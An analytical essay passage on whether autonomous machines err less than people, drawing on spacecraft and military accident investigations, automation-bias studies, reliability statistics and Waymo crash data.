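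Undetected targets are even harder to count. If a drone without a video link passes over three camouflaged guns and hits a wrecked truck, the unit that launched it may later see the truck burning, but it won't learn about the guns and may not know that the truck was already a wreck. Public videos don't provide this information either, because military units choose which attacks to post and have little reason to post their mistakes.

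Records of human pilots also have gaps. A pilot who hits a civilian car may report a military vehicle, either falsely or by mistake. If a pilot steers away after seeing a child near the target, a hit rate counts the flight as a failure or omits it, but it counts software that continues and hits the target as a success. Hit rates therefore treat some good human decisions as errors. A fair comparison would require records of why each attack failed and what each successful one hit.

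## Accident investigations of machines, people and the two together

War reports seldom show why a machine or a person failed. Accident investigators can often find out, because they have recordings of what the sensors measured and what the software or crew did next. They can't work out an error rate, because they don't investigate flights on which nothing went wrong. They also tend to work for the organisation whose equipment or crew failed, as in most of the cases below.

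### Ingenuity's last flights

Ingenuity, the small helicopter that reached Mars with the Perseverance rover, had to fly itself because of the signal delay. Like the rover, it measured its movement by tracking features on the ground, which it viewed through a downward-facing camera. Engineers had designed it for up to five test flights over flat, pebbly ground. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), it made 72 flights in almost three years, and by the end it was in a region of steep sand ripples with few features to track.

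SpaceNews reports that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times what its designers had allowed for. It seemed undamaged, so on 18 January 2024 the team sent it on a short vertical hop to work out its location. About 20 seconds after take-off, as it began to descend from 12 metres, the software could no longer find enough surface features. The helicopter hit the slope of a ripple while moving sideways and tipped over sharply. The strain snapped all four blades about a third of the way from the tip.

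The engineers call this the most likely scenario. They first suspected that the blades had struck the ground, but the similar damage to all four blades changed their minds. They can't rule out that fatigue or unseen damage from Flight 71 broke the blades just before touchdown. The navigation failure is better established than the order in which the parts broke, because the flight data record the loss of features.

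The helicopter crashed once in 72 flights, a rate of 1.4%, which is excellent for a machine built to fly five times. But its failure rate over featureless sand was probably far higher, because its last two flights both ended in hard landings on that kind of ground. Unlike the rover, the helicopter could not safely stop when it lost track of its own movement, because it still had to land.

### A lander that rejected the right altitude

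The software on Hakuto-R, a lunar lander from the Japanese company ispace, discarded correct information, whereas Ingenuity's software had too little. As the lander descended towards Atlas Crater on 26 April 2023, a laser rangefinder measured its distance to the ground, and its computer kept a separate estimate of altitude, updated from the lander's own motion. SpaceNews reports that the two agreed until the lander crossed the crater's rim, where the ground dropped by about 3 km and the measured altitude rose by the same amount.

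The software treated the sudden disagreement as a sign of a broken sensor and ignored the rangefinder from then on. According to ispace (2023), the lander slowed to less than a metre a second, as it should just before touchdown, while it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending at that speed until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres a second. (A free fall of 5 km in lunar gravity ends at about 127 metres a second, so the figures fit.)

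Engineers had included the filter to protect the lander from a faulty sensor. Whether the filter was sensible depends on the terrain. Suppose a rangefinder develops a fault that looks like a 3 km jump on one descent in 100 (an invented figure). Over a flat plain, hardly anything else could cause such a jump, so the software should reject the reading. On a route over a 3 km cliff, a working sensor produces the jump every time, so the chance that a jump indicates a fault is only about 1%.

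The company had planned to land on a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the lander's critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. The software made the wrong inference in flight, but people had created the conditions for it. The company said that everything appeared to match expectations until the scheduled landing time. Signals took little more than a second each way, but the controllers on Earth apparently did not detect the error or know that the lander was still 5 km above the ground.

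The company's next lander, Resilience, crashed on 6 June 2025 because of nearly the opposite problem. ispace (2025) found that the rangefinder had delivered valid measurements too late for the lander to slow down. The company ruled out the guidance software and the engines as causes, and found no sign that anyone had installed the rangefinder at the wrong angle. It concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as expected, and planned a further review with outside experts.

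Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended when the lander was at an altitude of 193 metres and moving at 42 metres a second. Stopping in that distance would have taken a net deceleration of 42² ÷ (2 × 193), or about 4.6 metres per second squared, nearly three times lunar gravity. Neither a pilot nor better software could have done much by then, though a pilot with a window might have noticed the approaching ground earlier.

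The two crashes make it hard to say how readily software should accept an unexpected sensor reading. A filter that rejected fewer readings would have saved the first lander, but it would make a later lander more vulnerable to false readings from a faulty sensor.

### Armstrong and the boulder field

During the first crewed Moon landing, Apollo 11 in 1969, Neil Armstrong noticed that the automatic descent was going to the wrong place. In the Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal, he describes it as heading into a crater the size of a football field, with boulders around it. He took over and flew across the rocks to better ground. NASA's mission report, reproduced in History Moments' *Apollo 11 Lands on the Moon* (2011), also states that an automatic descent would have ended in the boulder field. Armstrong's flying was not fully manual, because in the mode he chose, the computer still controlled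 the engine's thrust while he tilted the craft and adjusted its rate of descent.

Armstrong could see the boulders, while the guidance system was steering for a set of coordinates. But part of the difference between his landing and Hakuto-R's is that his team had tested its plan more thoroughly for the terrain it would meet. *Trip to Tranquility* describes how analysts built a model of the lunar surface, lit it for a particular date and time, and showed that pilots could recognise craters and steep slopes soon enough to fly past them with the fuel available. The analysts rejected many candidate sites as a result.

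One success is also weak evidence of how often people succeed. A pilot who could manage such a landing only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on the first attempt. The full record is only slightly better evidence. All six Apollo landing attempts succeeded, while five of the seven uncrewed Surveyor craft that NASA sent between 1966 and 1968 landed softly. If crews made no difference and the 11 successes were distributed at random among the 13 missions, the chance that all six crewed missions would succeed would be about 27%.

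The comparison is also out of date. When Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, its software matched pictures of the ground to a stored map and steered to a safe spot without human help.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

A person can also reject correct information. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft and recorded the radar data and the operators' actions. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could therefore compare the crew's memories with these recordings.

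The airliner was in the air for seven minutes. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and after one of its guns jammed, the ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim another. Equipment fell over in the control room and the lights in the displays flickered.

The misidentification began with a real signal. Aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio query, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship's identification supervisor selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol followed the airliner, but his equipment was still receiving signals from the area around the airport. Atmospheric conditions let signals travel unusually far that day, so he probably received the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The crew associated that code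 with Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14, and only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

This was a failure of human-machine interaction, since the equipment made the mistake easy to make. The next error is harder to attribute to the equipment. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, an operator began reporting that it was descending, eventually shouting. The tapes show that it climbed continuously, and his own console would have displayed this. The investigators suggested that stress had led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which is the "scenario fulfillment" that Arkin mentions. They also thought he might have read out distances that others mistook for altitudes.

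The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the investigators. A new watch arrangement had put an inexperienced officer in his usual post, which removed one of the checks on such reports. The captain had declined to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the possible threat, and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

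It is unclear whether software would have fired. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's information. Two senior officers who reviewed their report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had left a military airfield and had not answered warnings.

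Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so software would have needed a rule for acting on the data it had. Under a rule to attack any unidentified aircraft that ignored warnings and came within ten miles, the same 290 people would still have died, though a rule that counted a steady climb as evidence of a civilian flight might have spared them. Reading the instruments perfectly would have corrected only one of the errors made on the ship.

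The captain's orders were a response to an earlier miss. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. American commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. This lowered the threshold for firing and made a false alarm more likely.

Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight, and the investigators found no negligence by the crew. Readers may discount those judgements because the armed forces were assessing their own ship. The disagreement between the tapes and the crew's testimony is much harder to dismiss, because it embarrassed the people who published it.

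### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 made the reverse mistake by accepting an incorrect conclusion from the machine. Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computers classify approaching objects. Operators see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that Patriot batteries apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq. They also shot down a British fighter and an American one, killing three people. Another Patriot mistakenly tracked a third allied fighter, which bombed the Patriot's radar.

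A review by the US Army Research Laboratory puts the Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. That percentage depends on how many missiles Iraq fired, just as the friendly-fire share of casualties depends on the enemy's success. Allied aircraft flew roughly 41,000 sorties, so the rate was about one per 20,000 sorties, which is closer to an actual false alarm rate. But the Iraqi air force stayed on the ground, so any aircraft that a Patriot shot down was almost certain to be friendly.

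On 22 March, a British Tornado was returning from a mission when a Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that contributing causes were that the software's criteria for such missiles were too wide, the rules of engagement gave friendly aircraft too little protection, and the Tornado's IFF had failed (Caplin, 2004). The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, adds that the criteria covered missiles from all over the world.

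The Patriot's operators queried the aircraft and received no friendly reply. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although its crew thought it was working. The query was the operators' only independent check on the system's classification of the aircraft as a missile, and the lack of a friendly reply appeared to confirm it. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Tornado was destroyed three minutes after the system first classified it.

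The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor. Here the word means that the battery was working without its usual link to headquarters. People still decided to fire, but without the link they lacked a wider picture of the sky in which they might have found the Tornado.

The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that it found the transponder's failure caused the misidentification, and that the crew that shot the jet down had followed existing procedures without negligence. Both accounts can be true, because a crew that follows procedures will still shoot down a friendly aircraft if those procedures treat a failed transponder as evidence of an enemy.

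Training made the operators more dependent on the classification. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied". Trusting the software may be the best policy against a ballistic missile, because the crew has so little time, but it is dangerous when many allied aircraft are in the air.

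The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. It also criticised poor identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

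The loss of the American F/A-18 on 2 April shows how a crew can give up control unintentionally. Paul Scharre, who wrote the preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. He had not ordered anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

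### A school in Minab

A US strike on Iran in 2026 may be another combined failure, but the evidence is thinner. It hit an elementary school in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard site, on the first day of the American and Israeli air war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports nearly 200 civilian deaths and attributes the strike to faulty historical data, which it counts as human error. Arquilla's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* reports 150 deaths and calls the strike a "man-machine failure". In his account, the targeting system used data from before the school opened, and nobody checked recent satellite images.

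Arquilla calculates that striking about 500 targets a day left just under three minutes to consider each. That assumes one group examined them all in sequence; several groups working in parallel would have had longer for each target. Both pieces are commentaries, and neither cites a published investigation. They make it plausible that an unchecked database was the cause, but they can't show whether software or a person selected the school.

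### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias leads people to miss an event because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both errors in students who monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Students with an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, about 65% followed it, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

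Experts resist wrong advice better than novices, but not reliably. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 45%. None of them were under the time pressure of an incoming missile, so that can't explain the drop.

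A study closer to air defence suggests that knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while over-reliance appeared among people with some knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result is only weak evidence about trained crews.

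The Vincennes case makes a simple remedy harder to find, because the ship's air-warfare officer trusted his colleagues when he should have relied more on his console. Telling crews to trust their screens might have saved the airliner, but the opposite advice might have saved the Tornado. Both crews needed a reason to check the evidence behind the report, and enough time to do so.

### Less practice and harder cases

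Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest. They also expect the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and taking over requires skills that fade when the machine does the routine work. The operator then has to use those skills in an unusual situation, where even a well-practised person would struggle.

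Suppose an air-defence operator used to judge 1,000 aircraft a month, and software takes over the 980 easiest. The operator then gets 98% less practice and judges only the 20 hardest cases, so the operator's error rate will rise even with no loss of skill. Comparing that rate with the software's would be unfair to the operator, as it would be to the rover's planners, who got some of the worst terrain.

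Practice seems to matter more for judgement than for handling the aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they seldom did so. They had more trouble with the skills a supervisor of an autonomous machine needs most: keeping track of where they were, deciding what came next and recognising instrument failures.

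Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of the same effect among doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one growth of the relevant kind 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Patients were not assigned at random, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could account for part of the drop. The Patriot crews' skills had also faded, although the Army blamed the narrow focus of their training rather than the automation itself.

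### When a supervisor adds reliability

Supervisors do sometimes catch errors that would otherwise have been disastrous. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with many more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had caused the false alarm. As with Armstrong, this one case can't show how often other officers would have made the same decision.

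Repeated tests are more informative than accident investigations. In the cave search trial, an operator helped the robots find more objects. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A supervisor is therefore most likely to help with tasks the machine still does poorly.

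A short calculation shows why. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the supervisor corrects in time, and f the share of its correct decisions that the supervisor wrongly reverses. The error rate with supervision is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

and supervision reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f. Suppose the supervisor corrects 60% of the machine's errors. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the supervisor helps as long as he reverses fewer than 6.7% of its correct decisions. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the limit drops to 0.6%. As the machine improves, the supervisor has to intervene wrongly far less often, while getting fewer errors to practise on. (If one kind of error does more harm than another, each term needs a weight, as at the sentry post.)

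A supervisor needs evidence independent of the machine's conclusion to correct many of its errors. Armstrong could see the lunar surface through a window. Hakuto-R's controllers apparently had nothing that revealed the lander's mistake, and the Patriot crew's independent check had failed along with the Tornado's transponder. A person who sees only an icon labelled "missile" has no basis for approving or rejecting that label.

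Time matters as much as evidence. The airliner was approaching the Vincennes at five to six miles a minute, so if it had been an attacker, each minute the captain spent checking would have brought it that much closer. Supervision works better when the supervisor can wait safely. A search robot can usually stop while someone looks at its pictures, but Ingenuity couldn't. A radar crew that believes a missile is coming may also feel unable to wait, although switching off the radar can sometimes defeat a weapon that homes in on it.

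Training and accountability can make supervisors check more carefully. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some of their 24 participants to failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Both experiments were done in laboratories, where participants gave up little by checking and nobody was in danger.

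Armed forces could measure d and f for their own crews. Airport screening software already inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary luggage and records how many the screeners miss. An air-defence unit could run a similar test in a simulator that labels some friendly aircraft as missiles and some missiles correctly. The operators would have about a minute to decide whether to fire, as the Patriot's operators did before they shot down the Tornado. The test would have to stay in the simulator, because a crew that expected false missiles while on duty might hesitate over a real one.

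## How much evidence would show that a robot errs less

A robot that completes a hundred missions without a mistake may be excellent or just lucky. The number of missions needed to tell depends on how rare the mistake is. Search robots break down so often that a few weeks of work is enough to measure the rate, but attacks on friendly aircraft are so rare that a whole war may not provide enough cases.

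### What a clean record can prove

Let p be the chance that a robot fails on any one mission. If the missions are independent, the chance of completing n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to know how high p could be before a clean record became very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. At that limit,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n missions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on a robot's failure rate p is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. To show that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 missions, its testers need about 30,000 missions without a failure. If it fails once, they need about 47,000 missions in total, because the upper limit after one failure is about 4.7/n.

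The F-16's ground-avoidance system made 1,670 automatic fly-ups in testing without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 1 in 560. That limit is approximately three divided by the number of trials. The approximation breaks down with very few trials, so testers then need the exact formula, which puts the upper limit on the Delft racing drone's failure rate at 63% after three clean flights.

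### Comparing two failure rates

To show that the robot errs less than people, testers also have to measure the human rate. Let people fail at rate a and the robot at rate b, and give each of them n missions. The expected difference in failures is n(a − b), and chance makes the observed difference vary with a standard deviation of about √(n(a + b)). At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as real if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the expected difference has to be 0.84 standard deviations larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting n(a − b) equal to 2.8√(n(a + b)) and solving for n gives

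n = 7.84(a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

If people fail in 1 mission per 1,000 and the robot fails half as often, each would need about 47,000 missions to show the difference (7.84 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.0005²). People would fail in about 47 of those missions and the robot in about 24.

| People fail | Robot fails | Missions needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11,000 |
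| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 940,000 |

Large differences in common errors take fairly little data to detect. The search trial in Brisbane had 96 hidden objects in each condition, and it would have needed about twice as many to reliably detect the observed difference in misses, assuming the misses were independent.

The last row of the table uses the record of the Patriot batteries in 2003, which shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To show that new software made this mistake half as often, an army would have to observe 940,000 sorties with each system, as many as in about 23 invasions of Iraq. One such war without a mistake would not be enough, because after 41,000 sorties the upper limit on the new software's rate would still be about 1 in 14,000, which is higher than the old rate. The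 old rate is also very uncertain, since it is based on two shootdowns and the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700.

### Why war and disaster break the assumptions

These formulas assume that missions are independent, that the machine and the conditions stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. None of these assumptions holds in wars and disasters, where there are also often too few missions. For example, only a few robots entered the containment vessels at Fukushima, and they differed in design and route.

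Varying conditions can make even a very long record misleading. A robot might fail once in 100,000 missions in clear air and once in 100 in smoke. If 1% of its test missions involve smoke, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 9,000. At a fire where half the missions involve smoke, the same robot fails about once in 200.

Developers also keep changing the software, and strictly speaking each new version starts with no record. If a fleet carries out 2,000 missions a month and gets a monthly update, testers can't show from any one version's record that its failure rate is below 1 in 667. They can carry over some confidence from the previous version, but only if they have good reason to think the update did no harm.

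Evidence weakens in proportion to the share of failures that go unseen. If investigators discover only one failure in five, 30,000 missions with no known failure count as only 6,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. Uneven detection can even reverse a comparison. If an army records 80% of its soldiers' errors but only 30% of the errors of a drone that sends back no pictures, a drone that errs twice as often as the soldiers will appear to err 25% less. An opponent who adapts makes measurement harder still, because the failure rate changes while people are measuring it.

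### Three classic results

Engineers who build aircraft computers faced the problem of rare failures decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still be far too few for a good estimate.

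The two NASA researchers also examined some apparent shortcuts, such as extrapolating from how much a program improves as programmers remove its bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

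Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With better software, joint failures would be too rare to detect in time. If two versions failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not reveal it.

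Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how confident someone who knew nothing else about a system should be after a run without failures. They used Bayesian statistics, which combines a prior belief with new data. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through t more hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A robot that has worked for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of getting through the next 100, but only a 50% chance of getting through another 1,000. Greater confidence requires a strong prior belief that the robot is reliable, and Littlewood and Strigini found little to justify one. For example, if a company's development method has succeeded on all n of its earlier products, the chance of success on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 86% after five successes.

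Both papers concern a standard that nobody expects a soldier or a firefighter to meet. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a case where people fail so often that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. Butler and Finelli agree that testing can measure higher failure rates. It can easily measure how often a search misses objects, or how often the rescue robots broke down, which was every 6 to 20 hours. Testing is inadequate mainly for errors that people already make very rarely.

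Driving is such a case, because people drive a very long way between fatal crashes. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. To have an 80% chance of showing that they were 20% safer, they would need 11 billion miles, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, they would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

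Even these distances are too short, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. On the other hand, they ignored everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, a researcher who later reworked the problem with colleagues objects that no company would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe. But he agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident we can be in a car after it has driven safely depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

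### Driverless taxis

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare injuries. The project became the taxi company Waymo, whose cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's latest comparison with human drivers in the same areas. The approximate counts below come from the differences in crash numbers that EVwire gives.

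| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 48 | 3 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed | 370 | 70 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 860 | 155 | −82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so the main question is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo explains its method in an earlier edition, which covers 170.7 million miles. The company takes its own crash data from federally required reports. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and it counts crashes regardless of fault.

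People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the earlier edition's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 73%. Waymo did not adjust the human rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is. The company concedes that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

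*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion from older data. It reports that over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than people. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. This selection involved judgement, but even if the researchers had wrongly excluded as many crashes as they kept, the taxis would still have had 36% fewer crashes per mile than people.

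The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also criticised the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo chooses to publish its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates, and the good results apply only to Waymo.

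By December 2025 Waymo had recorded no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Austin, which its data show as a 100% reduction. In Los Angeles it had driven 37.9 million miles without such a crash, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its crash rate at 0.08 per million miles, about half the human rate of 0.15. In Austin it had driven only 10.7 million miles, which puts the limit at 0.28. That is above the human rate of 0.18, so the record there doesn't yet show that the taxis are safer.

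Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Even if nobody had died, the fleet's 220 million miles would fall short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock require. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it has probably passed 275 million since then, but reaching 11 billion at that rate would take over 50 years.

These taxis are good evidence that an autonomous robot can err less than people among pedestrians, cyclists and other unpredictable traffic. They are much weaker evidence about a battlefield. City streets have lanes, signs and rules that nearly everyone follows, and a taxi can usually slow down or stop when its software is uncertain. A crash is easy to recognise, and the law requires the company to report it. Hardly anyone on the road is trying to make the car fail. The human baseline is also different because it includes drunk drivers, and alcohol was a factor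 in 41% of the fatal crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. A taxi's crash rate in Phoenix is little help in estimating how often a military vehicle would drive into a shell crater, and no help in estimating how often it would shoot the wrong person.

### Substitutes for missions

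Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe through road tests alone, and recommended adding other evidence, such as simulation, mathematical analysis and pilot schemes.

A simulator can run a million missions quickly, and a million clean runs would put the failure rate in the simulator below 3 in a million. But if one real mission in 1,000 involves something that the simulator leaves out, the robot could fail on all of those missions, and the simulated runs would not reveal it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm for capturing space debris that seemed to satisfy some of its requirements in simulation, until tests on physical hardware exposed its limitations. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for showing that they are rare, because a single simulated crash can reveal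 a fault.

Fast testing helps most with systems that rarely make decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing could reach the first expected failure in 16 months instead of a million years. Planning software like the US Air Force's might benefit. But testers also have to judge whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it.

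A formal proof can cover every case, including those that no test would reach. Engineers describe the robot and its surroundings mathematically, then prove, for example, that the software will never steer a drone within two metres of a wall. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, the proof applies only to that description, so it does not cover a wall that is missing from the map. A proof that Hakuto-R's altitude filter worked as designed would not have saved the lander, because the design was wrong for the terrain. Proofs are also easier for software that follows explicit rules than for the trained networks that robots use to recognise things. Researchers have verified some networks, including one that interprets sonar for an underwater robot, but Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

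Staged deployment provides evidence while mistakes do little harm. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin over the next four years. An army could begin by having software record which targets it would have attacked while people made the decisions. This would produce an error count without endangering anyone, provided that somebody later established what each target was. The army could then let the software act where there were no civilians, such as against uncrewed boats in open water. But each stage changes the conditions, so a low error rate at sea would be weak evidence of a low error rate in a town. Fixes made between stages can also introduce new faults.

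Experts can draw on all this evidence, and their judgement is hard to avoid. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that it will continue to matter because safety claims are rarely certain, and that the experts' doubt should be included in the calculation. Even a small doubt can dominate the result. An expert who is 99% sure that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 missions has a 1% chance of being wrong. In the worst case, a misjudged robot fails every time, so the chance of failure on the next mission could be about 1%, a hundred times the claimed rate.

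Combining these methods gives more confidence than using any one alone, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's research laboratory, is somewhat more optimistic. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

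### Who bears the burden of proof

If the evidence will often be inconclusive, it matters who has to supply it. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that international law requires states to demonstrate that a lethal autonomous weapon complies with the laws of war before they deploy it. He therefore considers such weapons illegal until adequate research and testing have shown that they comply. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be prohibited, but it doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or how many tests are needed.

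Wood's main objection would apply even to a robot shown to err less than people. He argues that if robots are as precise and expendable as their advocates claim, there would be little need for them to kill, and making them lethal would cause unnecessary harm.

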